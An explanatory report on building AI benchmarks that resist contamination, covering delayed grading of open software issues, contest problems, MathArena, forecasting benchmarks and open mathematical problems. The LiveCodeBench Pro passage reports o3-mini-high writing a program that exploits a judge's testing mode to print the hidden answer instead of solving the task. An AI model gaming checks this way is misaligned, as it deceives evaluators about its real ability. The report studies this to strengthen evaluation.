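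The maintainers may also make design decisions after the agent has finished. For example, an issue might ask for a way to switch off a warning, and the maintainers might decide a week later to call the new option `quiet`. An agent that called it `silent` would have met the request but would fail the tests. SWE-rebench's check for missing names would flag some of these cases, but it wouldn't help if the maintainers had decided that the program should behave differently from what the issue requested.

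The evaluator also has to keep the agent's patch private until grading. Other agents can find the solution in a published patch, and a maintainer might adopt the patch, in which case the tests would fit the agent's own answer.

No published benchmark appears to have graded agents this way on issues that were still open when the agents ran. None of the steps needs new technology, so the likely obstacles are the wait for grades and the number of attempts that never receive one.

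### Grading without waiting for the fix

An evaluator who doesn't want to wait can write the tests. This would be easy for the username task, because the issue specifies exactly which input Django should reject. The evaluator can confirm that a new test fails on the current code, but not that it passes on a correct repair, because nobody has written one. The evaluator could write a trial fix privately, but that would mean solving every task by hand.

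Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *UTBoost* that patches that don't resolve the issue often pass the tests supplied with SWE-bench's pull requests, even though the programmers who wrote those tests knew the fix. They used a language model to generate more tests for these issues, which already had fixes. Someone writing tests for an open issue would have no known fix to work from, so their tests could accept wrong patches or reject correct ones.

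An evaluator can also grade patches against written criteria instead of running tests. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026), a language model writes a rubric, or list of grading criteria, from the issue and the current state of the code. An evaluator would have the same materials for an open issue. The model is told not to search the project's history for the fix, and it has to write a new rubric if a reviewer finds the first one defective. But a grader that only reads a patch may miss a fault that running the code would expose, and a rubric based on a wrong reading of the issue will penalise a correct repair.

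The third option is to ask the project's maintainers, who decide whether a real fix is acceptable. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tried this on tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests and said whether they would accept them or request changes. They would have turned down many patches that had passed the tests.

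That result partly reflects a higher standard. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), reviewers counted an agent's work as complete only if they found no missing functionality, inadequate tests, poor documentation, formatting errors or other problems with the code. A patch can fix the bug and still fail on documentation. An evaluator who relies on maintainers to judge patches therefore has to decide whether the score should measure repairs or contributions ready to merge. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a benchmark from the AI company Cognition that assesses both, using hidden tests and a rubric that the maintainers write.

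Agents already send pull requests to live projects, and maintainers' decisions on them are a ready-made check, but a merge is weaker evidence of a successful fix than it looks. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied agents' attempts to make slow code faster and measured 30 fixes that maintainers had merged. Nine of them produced no significant improvement on the main workload or made it worse. Most of the tests that came with the merged fixes also passed on the unfixed code, so they would fail SWE-rebench's before-and-after check and be useless for delayed grading. Performance problems are an extreme case, since slow code usually returns the right answer and ordinary tests don't measure speed.

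Submitting a patch for public review also ends the period in which the issue has no published solution. Private review avoids this but takes up the time of maintainers, who are often volunteers. No benchmark appears to have used delayed grading, evaluator-written tests or recruited maintainers to score agents on issues that were still open.

### The K Prize

The closest precedent is the K Prize, a contest that collected its tasks after entries had closed. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of Databricks and Perplexity, announced it in December 2024, offering $1 million to the first open-source AI to exceed 90% on a new version of SWE-bench (Konwinski, 2024, *Konwinski Prize*). He objected that anyone could train on the original benchmark's published test set.

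The first round of the K Prize closed on 12 March 2025 with 616 teams (Konwinski, 2025, *K Prize round one closed; what's next*). The organisers then began collecting the test set from issues filed after the deadline, so no entrant could have trained a model on them, whatever the model's training cutoff. This is a stronger guarantee than SWE-rebench's dates provide, because the organisers held the finished systems before the tasks existed.

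The winner, Eduardo Rocha de Andrade, received $50,000 for solving 7.5% of the tasks, according to Digital Watch's *New benchmark exposes limits of current AI tools*. At the time, the best systems scored about 75% on SWE-bench Verified. But *A new AI coding challenge just published its first results* reports that entries had to run offline with limited computing power, which favoured smaller, open models. The gap between the winning score and those of the best commercial models is therefore weak evidence of contamination. According to *AI Coding Challenge Results*, Konwinski was unsure whether the gap came from contamination of SWE-bench or from the difficulty of the new issues.

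The K Prize resembles delayed grading, but its organisers froze the systems, rather than their answers, before the solutions existed. A test set in the style of SWE-bench needs merged fixes, so the solutions were presumably public by the time the organisers ran the entries. The offline rule prevented entries from searching the web for them. To remove the need for that rule, the organisers would have had to run every system on each issue soon after it was filed, then wait for the tests.

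Konwinski promised another round and told TechCrunch that he expected people to adapt to competing "every few months". No later results appear to have been published, so it is still unclear whether scores would rise with practice.

### How many open issues 50 tasks would need

Suppose an evaluator wants 50 gradable tasks, the number that SWE-bench-Live adds each month. SWE-rebench turned 21,336 of about 450,000 pull requests into tasks, a yield of 4.74%. At that rate, the evaluator would have to start with

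$$\frac{50}{0.0474}\approx 1{,}055$$

open issues. The agent need not attempt all of them, because the evaluator can apply some of the filters beforehand.

| Filter | Before the attempt? |
|---|---|
| Licence, programming language, length of the issue | Yes |
| The project installs and its existing tests run | Yes |
| The issue is clear | Partly |
| The maintainers merge a fix for this issue alone | No |
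| The fix includes tests | No |
| The fix changes 1 to 15 files | No |
| The new tests fail before the fix and pass after it | No |

SWE-rebench's check for issue clarity only partly carries over to open issues, because its labelling model reads the reference fix and its tests along with the issue. An open issue has no reference fix yet, so an evaluator would need a person, or a model trained on issue texts alone, to judge its clarity.

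The most valuable filter to apply early is whether a project installs. If 31% of the issues belonged to projects that install successfully, the evaluator could discard the rest, run the agent on about 327 issues instead of 1,055, and still expect 50 gradable tasks. The true share could be quite different, because SWE-rebench's 31% counts projects rather than issues, and large projects contribute many more issues than small ones.

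Both numbers are probably too low, because SWE-rebench began with issues that already had a linked pull request. Many open issues never get one. Some are duplicates or misunderstandings, some describe a bug that nobody can reproduce, and others wait for a volunteer who never comes. If *q* is the share of open issues that receive a linked pull request before the deadline, the evaluator needs

$$N=\frac{50}{0.0474\,q}$$

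issues. If half of them do, the evaluator needs about 2,110 issues, and if a quarter do, about 4,220. With the same assumption about installation, the number of attempts rises to about 650 or 1,310.

The evaluator can turn more issues into usable tasks by choosing projects whose past pull requests show that maintainers resolve most issues and usually add tests. This narrows the benchmark, because more of its tasks will come from well-run and probably well-known projects.

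The issues that drop out also affect what the score means. If the agent repairs a bug that the maintainers never got to, the success doesn't count because there are no maintainer tests to check it. The graded tasks are the ones that maintainers thought worth fixing and fixed before the deadline, so they may well be easier than the full set the agent attempted. Extending the deadline brings in slower fixes but delays the result. An issue that stays open for a year gives the agent plenty of time to work without a published answer, but the evaluator may have to wait that long to grade the work.

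## Using contest problems before solutions circulate

Contest organisers write the problems, solve them and prepare the tests before any contestant sees them, so a verifier exists before any solution is published. An evaluator who runs an agent during the contest could have a verdict within hours. An open software issue, by contrast, usually has no tests until somebody fixes it.

In a programming contest, entrants submit programs to a judge, an automatic system that runs each one on hidden inputs and accepts it only if every output is right and it stays within time and memory limits. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng et al., 2025) describes how the contest site Codeforces prepares those inputs. Expert testers look for flawed or slow programs that would wrongly pass, and the problem setters add inputs until all of those programs fail. Contestants can also "hack" a solution by submitting an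 input that breaks it, and Codeforces adds each successful hack to the final tests. The tests are therefore complete only when the contest ends, and a program that passes in the first hour may fail later. But they are designed to catch wrong programs, whereas a programmer who adds tests to a pull request mostly wants to confirm one fix.

### How LiveCodeBench gets its tests

Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) made contest problems popular for this purpose with the benchmark *LiveCodeBench*. Their software copies problems from three contest sites and labels each with its contest date. The May 2024 version has 511 problems, with 267 from AtCoder's beginner contests, 235 from LeetCode's weekly and biweekly contests, and nine from Codeforces, whose problems were mostly too hard for the models of the time. The team left out problems with images and problems that accept several correct answers, because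 the verifier compares each output with a single expected one.

In one problem, the program receives a list of numbers and must count the entries whose values appear most often. For the list 1, 3, 3, 4, 4, the answer is 4, since 3 and 4 both appear twice. A program that counted each of those values only once would print 2 and fail.

AtCoder makes its hidden tests available, so the team used them directly. LeetCode does not, so the team had GPT-4-Turbo write small programs to generate test inputs. Each problem got two generators for random inputs and four for awkward cases, such as a list of identical numbers. The team then checked the inputs by running correct LeetCode submissions on them, and kept at most 100 inputs per problem. For some recent problems, they also added inputs on which submitted programs had failed LeetCode's tests.

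This method can't produce a verifier before solutions circulate, because it needs correct programs to check the inputs against. LiveCodeBench therefore depends on published answers in the same way as SWE-bench for its LeetCode problems, which make up almost half of the benchmark. The organisers had a verifier before the contest, but the evaluator couldn't access it.

The team scores each model only on problems dated after the model's training cutoff, or after the model's release if the developer hasn't published a cutoff. The model writes ten programs per problem, and its score is the share of programs that pass every test. To compare two models fairly, the evaluator has to use problems newer than both cutoffs.

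### Scores before and after the cutoff

The team also used the dates to check whether models did better on problems they could have seen in training. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its coding models in September 2023. Its 33-billion-parameter base model solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 and about 0% of those from September. The version trained to follow instructions also did much worse on problems released after August. GPT-4o scored lower on problems released since November 2023, its official training cutoff. Codestral, a coding model from the French company Mistral, scored 36.5% on problems from May 2023 to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones.

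With only about 18 LeetCode problems a month, single-month scores are noisy, but chance can't explain a fall from 60% to zero. GPT-4-Turbo and several other models showed no comparable drop over the same months, so memorisation is a much better explanation for DeepSeek's fall than harder problems. DeepSeek's researchers had noticed higher scores on the July and August contests and acknowledged possible contamination. Codestral's drop is much smaller, so a modest change in difficulty might account for it.

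The drops appeared almost entirely on LeetCode, while scores on AtCoder stayed fairly stable. Perhaps the training data contained more copies of LeetCode solutions, though the team didn't test this. Either way, using problems published after the cutoff matters more for some sources than for others.

A later edition of the paper, *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2025), has 612 problems and adds Anthropic's Claude 3 models to its list of contaminated models, citing a drop in their scores after April 2024. The evidence for this is weak. The earlier edition gives the models' training cutoff as August 2023, and Anthropic released them in March 2024, so they can't have memorised problems published just before the drop. Each point on the chart covers about 40 problems, so a model that solves half of them has a standard error of about eight percentage points. The later edition also reports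 no significant variation for Claude 3 across the months.

These models answered from a prompt without web access, so the drops are evidence about memorization. The drops do not measure how often an agent with a browser would look up a contest solution.

### LiveCodeBench has stopped being fresh

LiveCodeBench kept growing for a year after the first paper and then appears to have stopped. According to systems-analysis.ru (2026), the latest public release as of 10 July 2026 was still release_v6, which contains 1,055 problems from May 2023 to April 2025. Stanford AIMS Lab's *LiveCodeBench* entry lists the same number of problems.

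Under the team's rule, no eligible problems remain for a model released after April 2025 without a published cutoff. Developers can still report a score for a fixed period. Nous Research's *NousCoder-14B*, for example, reports 67.87% on problems from August 2024 to the start of May 2025. But a later model may have trained on every problem from that period.

The evaluation company Vals AI has also stopped running the benchmark on new models because scores are too close to the maximum. As of 1 September 2026, the top result on Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* (2026) was 90.52%, from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The newest problem was then more than 16 months old. The model may well be able to solve nearly all of these problems unaided, but their dates are no longer evidence that it did.

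### LiveCodeBench Pro and the claim of real-time capture

Zheng and colleagues built LiveCodeBench Pro partly because LiveCodeBench's rule about dates doesn't stop a model with tools from finding solutions online. Their set has 584 problems dated up to 25 April 2025. The problems come from Codeforces, the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) and International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) series, and a few university contests, but not from LeetCode.

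The paper says that each problem is captured during its contest or an online mirror, a parallel contest that lets outsiders attempt the same problems, when no accepted solution, hint or official explanation is available online. This is plausible for the moment of capture, at least when the mirror doesn't run later than the original. But a model with web access could look up a solution at any point until its run ends, and many of the runs came later, when solutions could already have been posted. The paper notes that OpenAI released o4-mini after the problems had been collected, so o4-mini can't have attempted them during the contests. The selection rules also require each contest to expose its full test set at the end "so that subsequent model runs" face the same tests as humans.

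The models could not look up solutions because they had no browser or command line. They received a problem and returned a C++ program.

Zheng and colleagues' grading is stronger because they submit the programs to outside judges, Codeforces and a similar site called QOJ, instead of generating tests. This helped expose an attempted trick by OpenAI's o3-mini-high on a problem from the 2025 ICPC Asia Pacific Championship. The program was supposed to find a hidden expression by querying the judge. The model instead wrote one that would print the expression if the input contained it. The input does contain it in a special mode for testing other people's solutions, but not in the real contest. The model wrote in its explanation that it had no proper solution to fall back on.

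Fresh problem sets also differ in difficulty, so a raw score from one contest can't be compared directly with a score from another. Zheng and colleagues handle this with Elo ratings, a system from chess. After a contest, Codeforces gives each problem a rating *d*, chosen so that a contestant with the same rating has an even chance of solving it. The chance that a model with rating *r* solves the problem is then

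$$P=\frac{1}{1+10^{(d-r)/400}}$$

The researchers choose the *r* that best fits the model's accepted and rejected programs, together with a prior assumption about likely ratings. The best model, o4-mini-high, was rated 2116, ahead of all but about 1.5% of human contestants. It solved 83.1% of the easy problems, 53.5% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. A score of zero on the hard problems is expected, because they are all rated above 3000 and the formula gives a model rated 2116 about a 0.6% chance of solving a problem rated exactly 3000.

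The published percentages for easy and medium problems all fit a test of 71 problems per tier, so the main results apparently come from a subset of the 584 problems. With a sample that size, the standard error on o4-mini-high's medium score is about six percentage points.

Ratings also fell on the newest contests. o4-mini-high dropped from a peak above 2300 to about 1900, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lost nearly 600 points in a few rounds. On LiveCodeBench, a pattern like this counted as a sign of contamination. Zheng and colleagues suggest instead that contest authors had begun to write problems that are hard for language models, to discourage contestants from using the models to cheat, or that contest styles had shifted. If contest authors did target language models, fresh contest problems are no longer a neutral sample, because they were written partly to be hard for the kind of model being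 tested.

### MathArena's quicker runs

MathArena comes closer to running models before solutions circulate. Balunovic and colleagues say they evaluate models between a few hours and a few days after a contest ends. Answers may already be online by then, but the models have no web access, and a few days is too short for a developer to train on the problems. The models get a tool only for problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that usually require programming. They may run Python or C++ code up to 20 times on each of those problems.

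Only models that exist at the time of a contest can be tested before its solutions circulate. GPT-5 has the highest average on four contests held in the first half of 2025, at 91.3%, but OpenAI released it that August. Balunovic and colleagues mark results from models released after a contest on the leaderboard, as SWE-rebench does.

When a contest problem asks for a number or a formula, a program converts the model's answer into a standard mathematical form and compares it with the official one, so that 1/2 and 0.5 count as equal. A language model checks the answer separately, and a person reviews any disagreement. Proofs are harder to grade because organisers usually keep their marking schemes private. MathArena's expert graders write their own scheme, modelled on the one the contest probably used, and two of them independently mark each anonymous proof. On the 2025 International Mathematical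 Olympiad, GPT-5 generated 32 proofs per problem and chose the best one for grading. It scored 16 of 42 points, three short of a bronze medal.

MathArena also has a better test for memorisation than looking for a drop in scores at a certain date. It compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, the US olympiad qualifier, and used human contestants' results to adjust for difficulty. Many models still scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 exam than expected from the human results, and QwQ-Preview-32B scored about 40 points higher. The discrepancy was much smaller on the less famous Harvard-MIT tournament. LiveCodeBench has no such human baseline, although the contest sites it uses record how thousands of people did.

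### Entering a contest while it runs

Most contest results for language models come from replays, in which the model attempts the problems after the contest has ended. *Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025), for instance, compares models with the medal thresholds of past IOI and ICPC World Finals. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached bronze in five editions of the IOI and silver in one. A replay shows whether a program would have passed, but the solutions have been public for months or years, so the model could have memorized them or looked them up unless the evaluator ruled out both.

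In a live entry, an AI system works on the problems at the same time as the human contestants, as happened at the 2025 ICPC World Finals in Baku. Codeforces (2025) announced a start at 11:00 local time on 4 September, with nearly 140 university teams. According to Google's post about its entry, quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog, an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think competed remotely under ICPC rules, with guidance from the organisers. It started ten minutes after the human teams, had the same five hours and solved 10 of the 12 problems. OpenAI's systems solved all 12, with GPT-5 answering 11 and an experimental model solving the last and hardest.

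ICPC regional rules give each human team one computer without internet access. An OpenAI researcher told Willison (2025) that OpenAI's models could run code but had no internet access. Willison could not determine whether Gemini had tools.

Even in a live contest, a solution can become visible before the end. If the human teams started on time, they finished at 16:00 and Gemini at 16:10, so a contestant could have posted code during Gemini's last ten minutes. Codeforces had also advertised an online mirror and a way to watch the teams' monitors during the contest. An agent with an open connection would have had to read code from a video stream or find a leak from the mirror, which seems unlikely, but the organisers relied on contestants being offline rather than on keeping solutions off the web.

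TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Google DeepMind Outshine Students at World’s Top Coding Contest* (2025) reports that Gemini solved one problem that no human team solved, so copying from the human teams also can't explain the whole result.

The table compares the timing, grading and tools of the four set-ups.

| Set-up | When the model runs | Who or what grades | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Any time after the contest | AtCoder's tests, or generated tests | None |
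| LiveCodeBench Pro | After the contest in at least some cases | Codeforces and QOJ judges | None |
| MathArena | Hours to days after, or later for newer models | Answer checker, or two human graders for proofs | Code execution for Project Euler only |
| ICPC 2025 live entries | During the contest | ICPC rules | Code execution but no internet for OpenAI; unconfirmed for Gemini |

A live entry is the cleanest of the four, but it produces very little data. Each of the 12 problems is worth more than eight percentage points, so solving 12 instead of 10 is only weak evidence that one system is better than another. A developer who finishes a new model the following week has to wait for another contest or settle for a replay.

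### Why an open connection gains little here

Contest problems are nearly ideal for testing without isolation, except that they hardly need the internet. The problem statement contains everything the contestant needs to know, and the solution is usually one short program that uses only the language's standard tools. Contestants don't have to understand a large codebase, install packages or read colleagues' discussions. Human teams compete without the web, so cutting off an agent's internet access doesn't make the task artificial, whereas it can for software issues.

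Internet access would help most on what Zheng and colleagues call knowledge-heavy problems. In one example, the task is to find the fewest bits to flip in a binary string so that it contains another binary string. With strings of up to a million characters, checking every position separately takes too long, but the fast Fourier transform, a standard algorithm, can count the mismatches at all positions together. A contestant with a browser could look up an implementation, but models already do well on these problems because they have seen such code many times in training. They are weaker on problems that require a new observation, and a search engine would help little with those while they remain unsolved.

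The tools that help models on contest problems are mainly offline ones. OpenAI reported a Codeforces rating of 2719 for o4-mini with a terminal, other tools and several attempts per problem. Without tools, Zheng and colleagues measured 1793 for its medium setting with one attempt and 2334 with ten. They attribute most of the remaining gap of about 400 points to tools. They say tools let a model compile its program and try the sample inputs, compare it with a slow but reliable version on small cases, and run small examples to find a pattern. An agent can do all three in a sealed environment, and the OpenAI systems that achieved a perfect score in Baku had that kind of access.

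LiveCodeBench concedes that contest problems may not reflect how people use language models, although its rankings agree well with those from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers. Neither ranking measures what an agent does with web access, such as finding the right documentation, judging whether a page is reliable or adapting somebody else's code. For contest problems, an evaluator can switch off the network and lose almost nothing.

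## Using unresolved events and open problems

Nobody has the result of next month's election or a proof of an unproved conjecture, so an agent can search the whole web without finding either. Tasks that ask for them therefore meet both the memory condition and the lookup condition. They also avoid a risk of contest problems, whose solutions can always leak because the organisers already have them when an agent starts work. However, evaluators need a way to grade answers that nobody can check yet.

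### Scoring a forecast

For a future event, the evaluator can wait. A forecasting test has these steps:

1. The evaluator writes a question with a resolution date and a source that will settle it. For example, will the number of protests in Niger rise by at least 10% by a given date, according to ACLED, a database of political conflict?
2. The agent researches the question on the live web.
3. The agent submits a probability. The evaluator stores it with a timestamp and accepts no changes.
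4. The evaluator waits for the resolution date.
5. The evaluator looks up the outcome in the chosen source and scores the forecast.

Grading is delayed, as it is for an unfixed software issue, but the outcome doesn't depend on a maintainer finding time to write a fix. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes using the same outcomes to train agents.

The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score. If the forecast is a probability *f*, and the outcome *o* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, then

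$$B=(f-o)^2$$

Lower scores are better. Suppose the agent gives an 80% chance that protests will rise. It scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if they do and 0.8² = 0.64 if they don't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Exaggerating doesn't help. If the event's true probability is *p*, the expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}[B]=(f-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

If an event has a true probability of 70%, a forecast of 70% gets an average Brier score of 0.21 and a forecast of 100% gets 0.30, where lower is better. The uncertainty of the event itself contributes 0.21 to every forecaster's average score. A round of near-certain events therefore produces better scores than a round of close calls, and evaluators have to adjust for this before comparing models that answered different questions.

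### FutureX and ForecastBench

Researchers at ByteDance and three universities built FutureX for agents that search the web. *FutureX* (2025) reports that the team started with 2,008 websites, narrowed them to 636 with language models, and then chose 195 by hand. These include news sites, entertainment rankings, government statistics, live financial data and prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a rough probability. For most sites, the team writes a question template and varies the details. One template, for a Chinese car website, is about which car will hold a given rank on a given date.

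In the last week of July 2025, the templates supplied 498 questions. The team also collected 487 questions from prediction markets but kept 36. They first removed harmful and subjective questions, such as whether the person asking would finish a certain book that month. They then removed most yes-or-no questions, because an agent can get half of those right by guessing.

Each model attempts a question on the question's start date, several days before the resolution date, and has up to 30 minutes. A model that ran later would have more information than the others and might find the result. After the resolution date, software checks the source website four times a day, and a language model extracts the answer.

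Most FutureX questions require a name or a number rather than a probability. *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (2026) reports that the benchmark had weekly rounds by March 2026. Open-ended questions about volatile outcomes made up 40% of the score, open-ended questions about stable outcomes made up 30%, and multiple-choice questions and questions with several answers made up the rest. An agent can often answer a question about a stable outcome by looking up the current value and assuming it won't change. This is a reasonable way to forecast, but such questions mostly test whether the agent can find the right page.

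The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which uses probability forecasts. Its questions come from four prediction markets or forecasting sites and five data collections, including Wikipedia and the economic database FRED (Karger, Chen and colleagues, *ForecastBench*, 2024). Software updates the question bank every night, and the institute releases a new question set every two weeks. By late 2025, each set had 250 market questions and 250 dataset questions (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, *How well can large language models predict the future?*).

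For each dataset question, the original design requires forecasts for eight dates, from seven days to ten years ahead, so some forecasts can't be graded until the 2030s. The institute waits 50 days before it ranks a new system, because shorter records are unreliable. The 2024 design also provisionally scores unresolved market questions by comparing each forecast with the latest crowd forecast, which rewards agreement with the crowd even when the crowd is wrong.

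ForecastBench has a baseline leaderboard for models without tools and a tournament leaderboard where entrants may use anything, including web search. Only the tournament tests what an agent can do with open internet access.

### Models against people in 2026

In July 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts from 39 superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Their median forecast had a Brier score of 0.096, better than the 0.122 of the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two years later, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The top system, Cassi's, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models.

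The test for Cassi gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data are compatible with equal accuracy but don't prove it. The superforecasters and the newest systems also didn't forecast any of the same questions. The institute compares them through older models that share questions with both, and it warns that this estimate becomes less reliable over time. It plans to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

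Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the 2024 participants worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally do better in teams. This is only partly fair, because Karger and colleagues report that the participants could read and discuss one another's forecasts for roughly the second half of the nine-day exercise. Its complaint about old data is stronger, since nobody knows how the same people would do on the questions that today's systems answered.

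Results from the forecasting website Metaculus are less favourable to AI. Its professional forecasters beat the bots in all four quarterly contests from mid-2024 to mid-2025, and *AI forecasting in 2026* reports statistically significant margins in three of them. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* puts the best off-the-shelf models of May 2026 close to the combined forecast of Metaculus users but well behind the professionals. That comparison leaves out specialised forecasting systems, which did best on ForecastBench. The best specialised systems may therefore have caught up with superforecasters on ForecastBench's questions, while general-purpose models probably haven't caught up with the professionals on Metaculus.

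### Questions about events that have already happened

A forecasting question can also meet the memory condition but fail the lookup condition. Karger and colleagues give the example of whether anyone would detonate a nuclear weapon in 2023. After 1 January 2024, this was still a fair question for an offline model whose training data ended before then, but an agent with a browser could look up the answer.

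Evaluators use past events because they don't have to wait for the outcomes. FutureSearch, for example, tests agents on 2,386 resolved questions using a frozen collection of web pages. As *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) points out, such tests give quick feedback but don't give agents access to the live web. They are a form of isolation, and they work only if the saved pages contain no hint of what happened next. Even the choice of pages can be a hint, because a search for a little-known candidate returns more pages if she went on to win.

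In *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), the task consists entirely of looking up the answer. Each of its 335 questions depends on an obscure fact published in the 90 days before the team built the benchmark. One question describes a software vulnerability disclosed in 2026, uses it to identify another in an email marketing tool, and asks for the year of the second. The answer is 2020, so only the clue is new. The team discarded questions that any of three human testers could solve within 30 minutes.

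LiveBrowseComp is meant to separate searching from remembering. On BrowseComp, an older benchmark of difficult web searches, one model without tools correctly answered 44.5% of the questions in at least one of four attempts. On LiveBrowseComp, all the models scored below 2% without tools and between 28.0% and 43.2% with them, so nearly all their success came from searching.

With search, all eleven models also scored 14 to 36 percentage points lower than they did on BrowseComp. Human testers solved about the same share of both benchmarks, 30% and 31%, which supports the team's view that the models had been relying on memory. However, some of the drop could come from the search service that all the models used, because obscure recent pages may be harder to find with it than with whatever the human testers used.

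LiveBrowseComp can measure how well an agent finds new information. It can't test forecasting or show that an agent worked out an answer unaided, because every answer was online from the start. Its questions will also become less useful over time, because future models may train on the facts, and the paper includes several questions with their answers, which an agent could find.

### Outcomes that are known early

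An event can be formally unresolved after its outcome is practically certain. The ForecastBench round of 28 September 2025 included a question on whether hostilities between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 uniformed casualties between 2 June and 30 September. Nearly four months of that period had passed, so an agent could look up the casualties so far and had to forecast only the last few days.

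Other outcomes become final before the deadline. The same round included a question about whether US health authorities would report 10,000 bird flu cases before January. If the count reached 10,000 in November, the answer would be public weeks before the deadline. Official statistics describe past events, so regional figures or a leaked draft may reveal the national total before it is published.

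The evaluator can avoid many of these cases by asking only about periods that begin after the forecasts are due. Once a question resolves, the evaluator can also check when the outcome first became clear and discard any run that ended after that point, just as they would discard a run on a software issue whose fix was already online.

A market price near 0 or 100% is a quick warning that traders may already know the answer. But it may also mean that the event is very unlikely, such as a human landing on Mars by 2030. Removing all questions with such prices would make the test less representative and discard many questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's public data, found that half of the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%.

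### Copying somebody else's forecast

An agent that can't look up an event's outcome may still find a good forecast made by others. ForecastBench gives models in its tournament the market price from about ten days before forecasts are due. GPT-4.5 submitted exactly that price on 26 of 122 questions, and its forecasts correlated with the prices at 0.994 overall. This put it at the top of the models' ranking on market questions in 2025, ahead of newer models. Bastani and colleagues concede that the result reveals little about its forecasting ability, and they expect more capable agents to find market prices on their own.

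Dominus calculated how well an entrant would score by submitting the supplied price unchanged. The table shows results for market questions in August 2026 on the Brier Index, which rescales the Brier score. On this index, guessing 50% every time scores 50, and a perfect forecast scores 100.

| Forecast | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| The institute's own models, without the market price (median) | 51.5 |
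| The institute's own models, with the market price (median) | 68.1 |
| The supplied market price, unchanged | 70.9 |
| The market price on the day forecasts were due | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters, from their 2024 forecasts | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

The institute's models did much better with the price than without it, but they would have done even better by copying it exactly. The superforecasters also had the price, and some mentioned it in their explanations. Their score comes from only 57 resolved questions, so the one-point difference between them and Cassi means little.

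Dominus also reports that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market price they were shown, and that none did significantly better after a correction for multiple tests. However, the calculation uses the price on the day forecasts were due, about ten days newer than the one supplied. The comparison is therefore harsh on an offline model but fair to an agent with web access, which could have looked up the newer price.

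Whether copying a market price is legitimate depends on what the evaluator intends to measure, as in CAISI's definition of contamination. A bank analyst forecasting interest rates would check the markets, so if the evaluator wants to know how accurate a system's forecasts would be in that job, using the market price is legitimate research. The agent still has to decide whether to trust the price, since it isn't the outcome.

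But copying existing forecasts spoils the measurement if the evaluator wants to know whether the agent can improve on them or handle questions nobody else has considered. The *Financial Times* tested an AI system on US interest rate decisions, and Good Judgment reports that the system matched the market while relying heavily on market data. Such a system could still be useful to the bank, but its result is little evidence of independent judgment.

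An evaluator who wants to measure an agent's independent judgment can choose questions that have no market or published forecast. Metaculus hid its professionals' forecasts during the contests so that bots couldn't copy them. Where a market exists, the evaluator can subtract the market's Brier score from the agent's, as the ForecastBench tournament does, so that an agent that copies the market gets no credit for the market's accuracy.

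### Problems that nobody has solved

Unsolved mathematical problems have no resolution date and may stay open for decades, so an evaluator can reuse them to test models released years apart.

A problem may be listed as "open" only because the person keeping the list doesn't know of a solution. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The mathematician who maintains the main online catalogue of these problems replied that the model had found existing papers he hadn't known about. That was useful research, but the problems had never met the lookup condition. An evaluator has to search the literature before the run and, after any success, search again for the method the agent used.

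Some solutions are easy to check without a reference answer. One counterexample disproves a conjecture that every number of a certain kind has some property, and a short program may be enough to confirm the counterexample. A general proof takes more work to check. Experts can read it line by line, or the agent can write it in a formal language such as Lean, whose software checks every step. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, because the agent could prove an easier statement instead.

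Many unsolved questions have no such formal check. UQ, a benchmark from a Stanford-led team, contains 500 unanswered questions from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, on subjects ranging from mathematics to history. Language models screen the proposed answers for errors, and people then check the ones that pass. The idea is that recognising a wrong answer is often easier than finding a right one. In the first results, from 2025, the best model passed the screening on 15% of the questions, and people confirmed only some of those answers.

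Automatic screening is weakest when correct answers are rare. Suppose an agent answers 500 questions and gets ten right. A screening model that accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones would pass nine correct answers and 49 wrong ones, so about one in six accepted answers would be correct. Counting every accepted answer as solved would credit the agent with 58 solved questions instead of ten. Experts therefore have to make the final decision, and few people may be qualified to judge an obscure question.

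Rare success also makes it difficult to compare models. Imagine a set of 68 open problems, of which one model solves two, or 2.9%. If every problem gave a model the same 2.9% chance, the probability of solving none would be

$$\left(\frac{66}{68}\right)^{68}\approx 0.13$$

An equally capable model could therefore solve none of the problems about one time in eight. A score of zero also doesn't distinguish a model that nearly completed several proofs from one that made no progress. With a budget of $300 per problem, a run could cost $20,400 and produce only a score of zero.

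Once somebody publishes a solution to a problem, the evaluator also has to remove that problem or isolate later agents. Removing solved problems leaves the next model with a smaller set that is probably harder, because the problems earlier models could solve are gone.

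## How quickly solutions are published

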